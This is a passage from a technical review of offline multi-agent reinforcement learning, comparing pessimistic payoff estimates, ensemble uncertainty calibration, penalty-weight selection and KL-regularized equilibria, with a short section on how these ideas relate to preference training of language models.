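An ablation on two Leduc datasets replaced CQL with an ordinary Q-learning method and changed nothing else. The solver then settled on strategies that an opponent could exploit heavily. Two other offline methods did about as well as CQL, so pessimism mattered more than its exact form. This is good evidence that pessimism can lower regret inside a game solver. Here too, the penalty is applied to responses, but the solver does not use those responses to certify an equilibrium.

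### When avoiding unrecorded actions raises regret

An earlier version of the same work shows the opposite effect. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) used a rock-paper-scissors dataset in which the second player always chose Rock. If both players keep to recorded actions, the first chooses Paper and wins every game. The second player could gain 2 by switching to Scissors and winning every game, so NashConv is 2.

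If the second player instead chose among all three actions at random, NashConv would be 1. The second player knows that no payoff is below −1, and Rock already earns −1 against Paper, so an unrecorded action cannot do worse. In the test on this dataset, a smaller CQL penalty led to lower NashConv, but on the dataset with Rock2, the solver failed without a penalty.

The problem also appeared in Leduc poker. Chen and colleagues computed an approximate equilibrium for the part of the game that each dataset covered. When coverage was partial, these solutions had high NashConv in the full game. Restricting the game this way bans both players from using moves that the dataset lacks, but real opponents can still use them.

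### A robot goalkeeper

Chen and colleagues also trained a robot arm to stop a person from throwing a ball into one of three baskets. Their data came from 50 games in which a skilled human controlled the robot and 150 in which it moved at random. For each method, 10 people made a total of 20 throws at each basket. The table gives the share of throws on which the robot won.

| Method | Worst basket | Average |
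|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 35% | 43% |
| Cloning only successful games | 45% | 53% |
| CQL alone | 40% | 68% |
| Offline Fictitious Self-Play with CQL | 75% | 82% |

CQL alone is pessimistic, but it trains the robot only against the recorded throwers. 11% of their throws went to the middle basket, and 28% missed the baskets. Fictitious self-play trained the robot against a better thrower, who missed only 4% of the time and aimed for the middle basket twice as often. Both methods used the same penalty, so the gain over CQL alone came from preparing for a changing opponent, not from pessimism.

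With only 20 throws per basket, the exact percentages are uncertain. The win rate also doesn't measure regret, because nobody searched for the best throwing strategy against each robot.

### When the solver can collect new data

Bighashdel and colleagues' variant of PSRO trains every player's response on one shared set of recorded games. It allows a useful comparison because it can be run with either pessimism or more varied play. In Leduc poker, the version with neither stopped improving well before ordinary PSRO did.

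The conservative variant from Bighashdel and colleagues sets a minimum number of records for each action in each state. If an action has fewer records than the minimum, the new policy must give it the same probability as the current mixture does. The policy can improve freely everywhere else. Bighashdel and colleagues tried minimums from 0 to 50 at every iteration and kept whichever performed best, which they acknowledge is impractical. Even with the minimum chosen this way, the variant beat the basic form but remained well behind ordinary PSRO.

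Targeted exploration did much better. While recording, each player follows the current mixture half the time and the response under training the other half, so the recording contains the moves the solver is evaluating. This variant came close to ordinary PSRO while using half as many training games. It matched ordinary PSRO when the solver also trained separate responses in the usual way every tenth iteration.

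In the billing game, if the recorded data contain no audits, the conservative buyer has to keep paying, while a buyer who explores tries some audits and exposes the padding. Pessimism can keep a bad response from being added to the list, but the conservative buyer still has no data on what an audit would find.

Bighashdel and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, if players explore with probability δ and the responses are within ε of the best, the final mixture is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the range of possible payoffs. They use δ = 0.5 for targeted exploration, which makes the second term equal to R. No player can gain more than R by deviating, so any mixture satisfies the bound at this setting. The support for using this setting is experimental, and the results average only three random seeds.

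The kind of exploration also mattered. Random moves worked best when they made up 10% of play, and above 40% they did worse than no exploration. Targeted exploration was better than none at every rate tested, up to 60%.

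## How well is uncertainty measured, and how much should it count?

COffeE-PSRO lowers each predicted reward by λρ, where ρ is the disagreement among four simulators and λ is a weight the user chooses. This helps only if ρ is high where the predictions are wrong. The weight must also be large enough to stop the solver from exploiting errors and small enough that it doesn't reject good strategies. Nguyen and Wellman could check both conditions against the real game, but someone with only a dataset cannot.

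### When every simulator agrees

PNVI measures uncertainty by counting the records behind each outcome, while BCEL takes the highest and lowest values among all the functions that fit the data. COffeE-PSRO trains a few models and compares their predictions. These methods can give very different measures of uncertainty for the same data.

Suppose the supplier in the billing game can pad a bill by any whole number of dollars up to 10. A clause in the contract voids any bill padded by more than 5, which leaves the supplier with nothing. Past suppliers padded by 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars, many times each, and always gained that amount. The solver knows only that the gain must be between 0 and 10, and doesn't know about the clause.

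| Measure | Range for $5 (true gain 5) | Range for $10 (true gain 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Every straight line that fits | 5 to 5 | 10 to 10 |
| Every line that fits, with or without a cut-off | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Four models that each fit a straight line | 5 to 5 | 10 to 10 |

All four models wrongly predict that padding a bill by $10 gains 10. Since ρ is zero, the penalty is zero however large λ is, and the solver pads every bill by $10.

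Counts avoid this mistake because using them requires no assumption about how one payoff relates to another. For the same reason, they give $5 and $10 the same uncertainty, although the pattern in the data gives the right answer for $5. They are also of little use for long bargaining histories, which rarely recur.

When a value range is computed from the functions that fit the data, it depends on which functions the user allows. If only straight lines are allowed, the range shows no uncertainty and misses the true payoff. Allowing functions with a cut-off brings the true payoff back into the range. This is why BCEL's guarantee assumes that the class of allowed functions contains a good approximation to the true values. Finding the ends of the range also requires searching the whole class, which is impractical for large networks.

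An ensemble is a substitute that needs less compute. It samples a few functions and relies on them to differ where data are missing, but nothing guarantees that they will. In COffeE-PSRO, the four simulators have separate networks for rewards and next states but share one network that predicts legal actions and each player's observations. Disagreement among the simulators therefore cannot reveal errors in the shared network.

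### Ranking errors and sizing them

Yu and colleagues compared penalties based on disagreement between networks with ones based on the range of outcomes each network predicts. The two did about equally well on D4RL, but the disagreement penalties did worse on tasks that required behaviour unlike the data.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six penalties with the true errors of learned simulators. They first tested the simulators on data from other policies. They then trained policies without a penalty, chose those whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real environment. This second test is closer to what an offline solver faces, because the search for a good policy has picked out the simulator's errors.

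The ensemble's standard deviation was among the best measures. For a running robot, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 on data from other policies, but only 0.61 on the exploitative policies. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and near 0 if they are unrelated.) For a hopping robot it was 0.79 in both tests. Two measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to outcomes were more elaborate but did badly, with correlations near zero for the running robot.

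Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties were better at detecting prediction errors than at detecting distance from the data. This can be an advantage, because a simulator may correctly predict the outcome of an unrecorded offer, as the straight lines do for $5, and a penalty based on distance would still discourage that offer.

An uncertainty measure can rank errors well and still get their size wrong. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator's five-member ensemble supplies a penalty like MOPO's. Over 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors at that length were smaller than one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. After one step, the figure was still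 only 16%.

Singh found two reasons why the spread was too small. The ensemble members shared 89% of their parameters, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The simulator also started every member's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, which kept their predictions from drifting apart. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. These results come from one robot, one gait and one dataset, and Singh did not train a policy to see how the errors would affect it.

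A larger λ can correct a penalty that is too small by the same factor everywhere. In Singh's tests, however, the spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step but by 42 over 368 steps. This growth matters less in bargaining because sessions are short, but the factor could also differ between common and unusual deals.

R2D, the rule that chooses mixtures in COffeE-PSRO, has no weight that could correct the scale of its uncertainty estimate. It treats the highest and lowest of four predictions as bounds on the true value. Even if the true value were statistically indistinguishable from a fifth prediction, it would fall outside that range 40% of the time. BCEL's bounds, by contrast, hold with whatever probability the user chooses, if its assumptions are true.

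### Calibrating on recorded data

A solver can compare the disagreement among its value networks with their actual errors on held-out data. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) divides the disagreement by a high quantile of those errors. On one hopping dataset, removing this step cut the score from 59 to 16, although the comparison used a single training run. The division applies one factor to the whole dataset, so it makes disagreement comparable between tasks but does not correct it in particular states.

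Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar comparison to choose the simulator's settings. They define the posterior information loss, which is the average information lost by using the learned simulators in place of the real environment. For simulators that predict normal distributions with known noise, it splits into two parts:

information loss = (error of the ensemble's average prediction) + (spread of its members).

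The error and the spread are both averages of squared differences, divided by twice the noise variance. Fellows and colleagues choose settings that make their sum small and the two roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the spread, the ensemble is too confident.

Their theorem bounds regret by the largest information loss under any policy, but in practice they estimate the error on the dataset. In the padding example, both terms are zero on the recorded bills, so the four models pass the test. The false prediction about $10 remains because no recorded bill contradicts it.

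Calibration may not carry over to new data, even when the data are similar. Singh rescaled the spread separately for each forecast length. On the published simulator, this put about 68% of errors within one standard deviation, but large errors were still too common. For models tested on unseen episodes, the rescaling worked in only 72 of 180 checks.

### Accurate payoffs and high regret

Nguyen and Wellman tested whether disagreement tracked error in bargaining by replaying each solver's listed policies in the real game. For each entry in the payoff table, they added the absolute errors in the two players' predicted payoffs, then averaged these sums over the table. Trials with higher average disagreement also had larger payoff errors.

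This is encouraging, but each point in the comparison is an average over a whole trial, so the comparison does not show whether ρ identifies the particular deals that a simulator gets wrong. Nguyen and Wellman found that disagreement about rewards worked better than disagreement about next states. That result may be specific to games like bargaining, where next states are easy to predict, and might not hold in football.

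Higher values of λ and α (the share of training games that reward a policy only for keeping play predictable) generally made the payoff tables more accurate, but regret was lowest at moderate settings. By contrast, on 1,000 random games, R2D tended to lower regret while making the payoff tables less accurate.

Payoff accuracy depends only on the policies the solver lists, but regret also depends on deviations it never listed. In the billing game, a payoff table containing only padding and paying can be exactly right while the duality gap is 3. A heavy penalty limits the list to familiar policies, so it can make the table more accurate without lowering regret.

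### How heavy should the penalty be?

Nguyen and Wellman tried nine combinations of λ and α on datasets of 1,000 random games. The table shows average regret when R2D chose the mixtures both during the search and at the end.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 2.89 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| λ = 4 | 2.49 | 2.12 | 2.87 |
| λ = 6 | 3.43 | 3.75 | 3.64 |

Nguyen and Wellman ran five trials of each combination and then five more of the one that was ahead, so the figure of 2.12 averages ten trials and every other figure averages five.

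At α = 0.2, the experiment doesn't show that λ = 4 is better than λ = 2, because the difference between 2.26 and 2.12 has a standard error of about 0.23. The rise to 3.75 at λ = 6 is much larger than chance would explain. OEF with R2D, which has no penalty, averaged 3.25 over ten trials on the same type of data, so λ = 6 may be worse than no penalty.

Ordinary replicator dynamics did best with λ = 4 and α = 0.3. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that R2D needs smaller values because it is already cautious. Higher values of α tended to raise regret in early iterations, but it often then fell steeply, sometimes below the level reached with other settings.

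Nguyen and Wellman do not know whether the same values would suit other games, and single-agent results suggest that they might not. When Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 robot datasets, the best weight ranged from 0.21 to 39. Some of this variation came from different penalties, but the best weight still ranged from 0.99 to 37 among the six datasets where the ensemble's standard deviation was the best penalty.

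The effect of a given weight also depends on the size of the ensemble. COffeE-PSRO's ρ is based on the largest difference between any two simulators, and this difference grows as simulators are added. If predictions of a single reward are normally distributed, the expected difference between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations for four simulators and 3.08 for ten. Moving from four to ten without changing λ would therefore raise the penalty by about half.

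Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight automatically during training to meet a fixed target for the penalty. With longer rollouts and the same target for every task, this method scored 49 on average, compared with 34 for MOPO tuned separately on each task. Searching for the best settings on each dataset raised the average to 65. An automatic rule can provide a reasonable default, but someone still has to choose the target.

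### Why simulated scores favour no penalty

Nguyen and Wellman tuned COffeE-PSRO over 100 trials, and for each one they trained about 40 new opponents in the real game to measure regret. They also used the real game to choose how much weight the OEF baseline gave to behaviour cloning. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov measured how each method's performance changed with the number of real-environment tests allowed for tuning, and concluded that behaviour cloning outperformed the others.

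The obvious substitute is to run the solver with several weights and keep the one that scores best in the learned simulator. This favours a weight of zero. Let R(π) be the simulated return of a response π, and U(π) the total disagreement along its play. The solver looks for

J(λ) = max over π of [ R(π) − λU(π) ].

U is never negative, so raising λ never raises J, and choosing λ by J favours λ = 0. Scoring each response by R alone also favours λ = 0, because the response trained with that setting maximises R. Simulated regret does too, because without a penalty PSRO keeps adding responses until none gains anything in the simulator, so its simulated regret ends near zero if training works well.

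*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies that decide when to hold buses at stops, then selects the one with the highest average value, as estimated by the learner itself. If the candidates differ in how heavily they penalise uncertain values, this rule tends to favour the least cautious one, because the penalty is designed to lower the estimate.

Evaluating each policy independently seems better, but one way of doing this, fitted Q evaluation, ranked policies poorly in a test that was almost exactly the problem of choosing λ. Fitted Q evaluation holds a policy fixed and repeatedly trains a Q function on the recorded rewards plus the estimated value of that policy's next action. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) tested it on 90 policies for Atari video games in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* They trained the policies with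 conservative Q-learning, varying the penalty strength and the number of training steps.

They also proved that choosing the best policy is as hard, in the worst case, as estimating a policy's value. A method that reliably chooses the better of two policies could also be used to find the value of a policy π. We would add a first move to the task that offers a choice between stopping with a known reward and continuing with π. The method's choice shows whether π is worth more than the reward. Repeating this with different rewards narrows the range of possible values until the value is known.

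As a result, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Fitted Q evaluation avoids this growth if the data cover every candidate policy and the Q functions are flexible enough. That coverage is hard to guarantee when the candidates span a range of penalty weights, because the lightly penalised ones stray furthest from the data.

Fellows and colleagues report better results with an ensemble. After choosing the simulator's settings as described above, they pick the policy settings with the highest predicted value. This method matched or outperformed selection by fitted Q evaluation, which itself needed tuning in the real environment. But they warn that value estimates are biased when coverage is poor, and they treat a large ensemble spread as the warning sign. Predicted value is also a doubtful guide for choosing a penalty's weight inside the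 same simulator, because it favors the policy that best exploits the shared errors.

### Estimating exploitability from records

All these single-agent methods estimate what a policy earns, but solving a game requires knowing what an opponent could gain against that policy. Abe and Kaneko (2020), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, estimate this quantity, called exploitability or the duality gap, from recorded games.

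They start with a doubly robust estimate of the value of any pair of strategies, which combines a learned Q function with the rewards in the data:

v̂ = average over recorded games of Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ [ wₜ (rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + wₜ₋₁ V̂(sₜ) ].

Here aₜ is both players' moves at step t, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new strategies' moves. The weight wₜ is the probability of the recorded moves up to step t under the new strategies, divided by their probability under the behaviour policy, with w₀ = 1. The estimate is unbiased if either Q̂ or the weights are right. When only the weights are right, the recorded rewards correct the errors in Q̂.

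Abe and Kaneko estimate exploitability by fixing each player's strategy in turn and searching for the opponent's strategy with the highest estimated value. The sum of the two values is the estimated exploitability. When comparing several pairs of strategies, they select the pair with the smallest estimate. A second version of the estimator replaces wₜ with the ratio of how often the new and recorded strategies reach the same state and moves, which avoids multiplying ratios over a long game.

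Their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded games, assuming a fixed upper limit on the probability ratio at each step. It also depends on the hardest pair of strategies to evaluate among all those considered, not only on deviations from the candidate. If any strategy is allowed, this amounts to requiring data on every combination of moves. A smaller set of strategies may need less data, but the estimate then ignores any deviation outside the set.

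Abe and Kaneko tested selection on rock-paper-scissors, using 250 recorded games. In the one-round game, the two versions of the method reduced exploitability from 1.00 for the recorded strategies to 0.04 and 0.05. Selection was much harder in a two-round game where the first result changed the later payoffs. Both versions reduced exploitability only from 39.6 to about 20, even though the candidates included a near-optimal pair. In a small football game, exploitability was too difficult to calculate accurately, so Abe and Kaneko compared win rates instead.

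The method would probably not have worked for choosing λ in COffeE-PSRO. The theorems cover two-player zero-sum games in which both players see the state, but bargaining is a general-sum game with hidden values. The value formula could be extended to estimate each player's regret separately, but the data would still be too sparse. COffeE-PSRO's policies always take the same action in the same situation, while random players have about 26 choices per turn. If a pair of policies reaches a deal on the second turn, roughly one or two of 1,000 random games would contain the same opening offer followed by acceptance. Evaluating longer sessions and the deviations from them would depend almost entirely on Q̂. Records of equilibrium play would be worse, because many deviations could never appear in them.

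### A cautious way to choose

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for an accurate estimate by choosing the candidate with the lowest upper bound on its equilibrium gap. A user could choose a penalty weight the same way. They would run the solver with λ = 2, 4 and 6, train the most profitable deviations from each solution using optimistic estimates, and keep the solution with the lowest bound.

BCEL is impractical because it searches every joint policy, which would be unnecessary with only three candidates. Each player's deviations would still have to be searched, but that is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Nguyen and Wellman did not try this approach. If the four simulators supplied the estimates, the bound would miss any error that all four share. More cautious estimates might make the bounds for all three solutions too high for a comparison to be of much use.

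A small amount of real play would make the choice easier. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this for a single learner, which can use a limited number of real interactions to choose among policies trained with different settings and improve them. In a game, measuring regret would normally mean training new opponents, which could use up those interactions quickly. Playing the solutions against each other takes fewer. If a policy trained with λ = 2 earns more against the λ = 4 solution than that solution earns against itself, the difference is a lower bound on the λ = 4 solution's regret, apart from sampling error. This test can reveal a bad weight without training new opponents, but it cannot rule out successful deviations that none of the candidates uses.

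## Can staying close to recorded behaviour replace pessimistic estimates?

A solver can use estimated payoffs without lowering them and still be cautious, by limiting how far the players' strategies move from a fixed reference policy, such as a copy of the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues use a simple version of this when they mix a solver's policy with a cloned one. Three papers from 2026 instead penalise movement away from the reference policy, and prove guarantees for solvers that have no pessimistic estimates. Some of their error bounds also shrink faster with more data than those of PNVI and BCEL, but they apply to a different gap.

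The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one policy departs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

If the reference policy chooses each of two actions half the time, always choosing one of them has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. If the reference chooses an action 2% of the time, always choosing it has a divergence of log 50, or 3.9. Any use of an action that the reference never chooses makes the divergence infinite.

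### The penalised game

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang study two-player zero-sum games in which both players see a situation x and then make one move each. The payoff g(x, a₁, a₂) lies between −1 and 1. Player 1 tries to raise the following quantity and player 2 tries to lower it:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ g(x, a₁, a₂) ] − (1/η) KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The signs mean that each player pays for leaving the reference. A larger η makes the penalty weaker.

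Player 1's best response to π₂ now has a simple form, known as a softmax:

π₁(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp( η × average payoff of a against π₂ ).

If one action earns 1 more than another, the best response with η = 1 multiplies the reference odds of choosing it over the other by 2.7. With η = 10, the factor is about 22,000. A small change in payoffs therefore changes the best response only slightly, whereas in an ordinary game it can switch a player from never choosing an action to always choosing it. The penalty also leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium.

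### Plain least squares

The algorithm has two steps and no allowance for uncertainty.

1. From a class of possible payoff functions, it picks the function ĝ with the smallest total squared error on the recorded payoffs.
2. It computes the equilibrium of the penalised game, using ĝ in place of the true payoffs.

Let π* be the true equilibrium of the penalised game and π̂ the algorithm's answer. Let ℰ be the largest error in the estimated average payoff of any action against an opponent who plays π*. The proof bounds how far player 1's payoff against π̂₂ could exceed the value of the game. The same argument applies to player 2.

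1. Player 1's possible gain is the sum of two amounts. One is what a best response to π̂₂ earns beyond what π₁* earns against it. The other is what π̂₂ concedes to π₁* beyond what π₂* would. Each amount compares a policy with a best response, and in the penalised game such a difference is exactly the KL divergence between the two, divided by η.
2. All these policies are softmax policies. If the exponents of two softmax policies differ by at most d, their KL divergence is at most d²/2. The exponents differ because the payoffs are wrong and because the opponent's policy has changed, so both differences enter the bound as squares.
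3. The probabilities in π̂ and π* differ by at most 2ηℰ in total. Errors that matter only when both players leave π* enter the two players' conditions with opposite signs and cancel, which leaves the errors against π*.
4. Combining these steps bounds player 1's gain by (2η + 10η³) times the average of ℰ².
5. If the data have unilateral coverage around π*, the average of ℰ² is at most a coverage constant C times the average squared error on the data. Least squares makes that error shrink as 1/n.

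With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap of the penalised game is therefore at most of order

(η + η³) C log(|G|/δ) / n,

where |G| is the number of functions in the class, which must include the true one.

Payoff errors shrink only as 1/√n, but the gap shrinks as 1/n because it depends on their square. Suppose action B is really better than action A by 0.05, but the data make A look better by 0.05. A player without a penalty chooses A and loses 0.05. With η = 1 and a coin-toss reference, the best penalised policy chooses A 48.75% of the time, while a penalised player who trusts the data chooses it 51.25% of the time. This difference lowers the penalised payoff by 0.00125. Making both payoff differences ten times smaller would shrink the loss without a penalty tenfold and the penalised loss a hundredfold.

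The bound of order 1/n in this comparison doesn't include the loss caused by the penalty itself. Even with perfect estimates, the penalised player chooses A almost half the time and gives up 0.024 in ordinary payoff.

Computing the exact equilibrium can be slow when there are many situations, so *Beyond Pessimism* also gives a version that uses self-play on the estimated payoffs. In each round, both players move part of the way towards the softmax response to the other's current policy. The method returns the policies from the last round, without averaging over rounds. After T rounds, using self-play instead of the exact equilibrium adds at most 24η/√(T + 1) to the gap. Getting this bound below 0.1 with η = 10 would take nearly 6 million rounds, although none of them needs new data.

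### More players

In *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, Chen and Zhang extend the approach to one-move games with m players and general-sum payoffs. Their General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE) fits each player's payoffs by least squares and computes a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. Its total regret in that game is at most of order

m η C e^(ηm) log(|G|/δ) / n.

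The proof uses a different cancellation from the one in zero-sum games, which isn't available here. A player's estimated regret can be wrong because the solver misjudges either the best response or the current policy. At the equilibrium that GANE computes, the current policy is already the best response in the estimated game. Both mistakes then involve the same payoff errors, averaged over the same play but with opposite signs, so they cancel and only squared errors remain.

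The errors cancel only if the players choose independently. Chen and Zhang's faster algorithm, GAMD, looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium by averaging the players' joint behaviour over many rounds of self-play, and this average can be correlated. For example, two robots might both keep left in half the rounds and both keep right in the others. A robot that deviates alone breaks the correlation, so its payoff depends on a different mix of joint actions. The errors then no longer cancel, and the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, the same rate BCEL achieves with pessimism. GANE has the better rate, but it has to compute a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

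Chen and Zhang also replace the usual coverage condition with one that requires the data to cover every case in which one player deviates while the others follow the reference policy. Because the user knows the reference policy, they can judge the data without first knowing the equilibrium. The drawback is a factor of e^(ηm), which accounts for the distance between the reference policy and the policies the solver finds. With ten players, this factor is about 22,000 at η = 1 and 485 million at η = 2.

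### Longer games

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, treat games of H steps. Their method, Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), works backwards from the last step, as PNVI does. At each step it fits the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state by least squares, and then solves a penalised one-move game in every state. It subtracts nothing for uncertainty. A second algorithm, SOS-MD, replaces the exact solution in each state with self-play. The stated bound for ROSE is of order

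(η H⁵ + η³ H⁹) C log(|Q|/δ) / n,

where |Q| is the number of value functions the solver considers.

The theorem comes with a condition on η that almost no game can meet. Let p be the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. After multiplying out, the condition is

η + log(1/p) ≤ 1/(4H²).

If the reference mixes two actions in any state, p is at most one half and log(1/p) is at least 0.69, but the right side of the condition is never more than 0.25. The condition therefore holds only when the reference takes a single action in each state. Any other policy then has an infinite penalty, which leaves the players no choice and the solver nothing to learn. As stated, the theorem doesn't establish the 1/n rate for any multi-step game in which the players have a real choice.

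The log(1/p) term comes from a crude limit on how large the penalties can become. The proof in *Beyond Pessimism* avoids such a term by showing that softmax policies stay within a certain distance of the reference, so a similar argument might repair the result. Even without the term, η could be at most 1/400 in a ten-step game. Ten rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 10 points. If one action were worth that much more than another, its odds would rise by only 2.5%, so the solver would find an equilibrium among policies that hardly differ from the reference.

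### What the data must cover

*Beyond Pessimism* assumes unilateral coverage, as Cui and Du do, but around a different equilibrium. A softmax policy gives some probability to every action that the reference allows, so the equilibrium of the penalised game mixes all of these actions, even if the original game has an equilibrium in which each player always takes the same one. If no pattern links the cells of the payoff table, the data must therefore include every combination of allowed actions. For a game with such an original equilibrium, PNVI may need only the row and column that meet there. Cells that the penalised equilibrium rarely reaches need few records, but they can't be missing altogether.

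In one of the earlier zero-sum games, the row player wants a high payoff, and the data cover every cell except (a2, b2), whose true payoff is 1.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | 1 (not in the data) |

PNVI finds an exact equilibrium of this game from the three recorded payoffs. Suppose a KL solver with η = 5 estimates the missing payoff as 0, and the reference policy for both players chooses each action half the time. The row player then chooses a1 94% of the time, and the column player chooses b1 57% of the time. Although the estimate is wrong, the duality gap in the original game is only 0.06.

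If the column player's reference instead chooses b2 90% of the time, the column player chooses b1 only 25% of the time, and the gap is 0.72. Weakening the penalty doesn't help, because the gap approaches 0.8 as η grows. In the estimated game, b1 and b2 are equally good against a row player who always chooses a1, so the reference determines the choice between them. The coin toss worked because it happened to break the tie safely.

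Chen and colleagues (not the group behind Offline Fictitious Self-Play) call the KL term's effect implicit pessimism. They argue that an action the reference almost never takes will remain very unlikely whatever its estimated value. This is exactly true only when the reference probability is zero. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a wrong estimate can multiply an action's odds by up to 7.4 when η = 1, and by up to 485 million when η = 10. In the second case, an action that the reference takes 1% of the time could become almost certain.

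The KL penalty also does not depend on the number of records. If the reference audits 2% of bills, always auditing has the same penalty whether the data contain ten audits or ten million. PNVI's adjustment shrinks automatically as records accumulate, whereas a KL solver can move further from the reference only if the user raises η.

### The gap in the original game

An exact solution to the penalised game can still be easy to exploit in the original game. Suppose the solver knows all four payoffs in the billing game exactly. The reference copies the recorded players, so it pads half of all bills and audits 2% of them. The table shows the equilibrium of the penalised game for three values of η.

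| η | Supplier pads | Buyer audits | Gap in the penalised game | Gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 0 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 35% | 52% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 26% | 50% | 0 | 0.02 |

In the original equilibrium, the supplier pads 25% of bills and the buyer audits 50%. With η = 1, the buyer stays so close to the recorded behaviour that padding remains profitable.

If the recorded buyers never audited and the reference copies them, no value of η helps. The penalised game rules out auditing both as a strategy and as a deviation. The data cover everything that remains, so the theorem applies and the penalised gap is zero. In the original game, the supplier pads nearly every bill as η grows, and the gap approaches 3.

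When the reference does allow every action, a short calculation connects the two gaps. Removing the penalties can make a deviation more attractive by at most log(1/p)/η for each player, where p is again the reference's smallest positive probability. Therefore

original gap ≤ penalised gap + 2 log(1/p)/η.

A user who wants to solve the original game has to raise η to shrink the last term, but this also raises the factor η + η³ in the bound on the penalised gap. If C stays bounded, the combined bound shrinks fastest when η grows as n^(1/4). The bound then shrinks as n^(−1/4), slower than the 1/√n rate of pessimistic methods.

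Suppose each player has ten actions, the reference is uniform, and ℰ is 0.01. The best choice of η is then about 5, which gives a combined bound of about 1.2 on a gap that can never exceed 2. If every estimated payoff is within 0.01 of the truth, solving the estimated game without a penalty gives a gap of at most 0.02. The KL method may do much better than its bound, as it does in the billing game, but the theorem guarantees little about the original equilibrium.

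The trade-off is worse for GANE because of its exponential factor. With two players, two actions each and a uniform reference policy, reducing the error added by the penalty to 0.1 requires an η of about 14, which makes the factor e^(ηm) about a trillion. If η grows slowly enough with n to keep the estimation error under control, the bound for the original game shrinks only as 1/log n.

Chen and colleagues list ROSE's rate of 1/n beside the 1/√n of PNVI and BCEL, but the 1/√n rates are for the gap in the original game. No solver can beat 1/√n there in the worst case. With n noisy records, a solver can't reliably tell which of two actions is better if their average payoffs differ by about 1/√n, and choosing the wrong one loses that much.

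The fairest comparison is with earlier work by Ye and colleagues, who used pessimistic estimates in the same kind of penalised one-move game and proved a rate of 1/√n. *Beyond Pessimism* improves on that bound with a simpler algorithm, which shows that pessimism is unnecessary in such games when coverage is good. A pessimistic algorithm isn't necessarily slower, though, since a better proof might establish the same rate for it.

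### Why these papers have language models in view

When developers train a language model on people's preferences, the penalised game may be the one they want to solve. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already includes a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. The original model is the reference policy, so the developers already have it, and a trained model that moves away from it may lose abilities it learned earlier.

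In the main example of *Beyond Pessimism*, the situation x is a user's prompt, the two actions are two candidate responses, and the payoff records which one a person preferred. Chen and colleagues treat this as a game because real preferences can form a cycle, which the usual Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. That model gives every response a single score, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, it predicts that they prefer A to C. If people prefer a short answer to a detailed one, a detailed answer to a funny one and a funny answer to a short one, no set of scores fits. The game still has an equilibrium. Without a penalty, it is a mixture of responses, and no response beats this mixture more than half the time.

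Count-based pessimism is also impractical for long responses. Least squares followed by self-play is closer to how developers already train models. ROSE is meant to extend this approach to multi-turn conversations and to models that use tools between messages. None of the three papers includes experiments, so they don't show whether leaving out pessimism works well in practice.

The opponent in this game is a rival source of responses that exists only for training. If the penalty rules out an unusual response, nobody can use that response to exploit the model as a buyer can exploit a supplier who pads. A solver for bargaining or poker, however, has to prepare for opponents who face no penalty for leaving the reference.

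### Constrained Exploitability Descent

Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Constrained Exploitability Descent*, tested a policy constraint in ordinary zero-sum Markov games. (They are a different group from the Lu and colleagues who compared uncertainty penalties.) Their method, CED, needs no learned simulator. It builds on Exploitability Descent, which repeatedly finds the opponent's best response to a player's current strategy and adjusts the strategy to do better against it. CED adds the kind of constraint that single-learner offline methods use to keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour.

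A constraint like this usually hurts a single learner, whose best policy can always take one action in each situation. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses Rock, the best policy is to always choose Paper, which earns 1 per game. With a KL penalty, η = 1 and a reference that chooses all three actions equally, the player chooses Paper only 67% of the time and earns 0.58, a loss of 0.42 per game. But if two players with the same penalty and reference play each other, the equilibrium is to choose all three actions equally, just as it is without the penalty.

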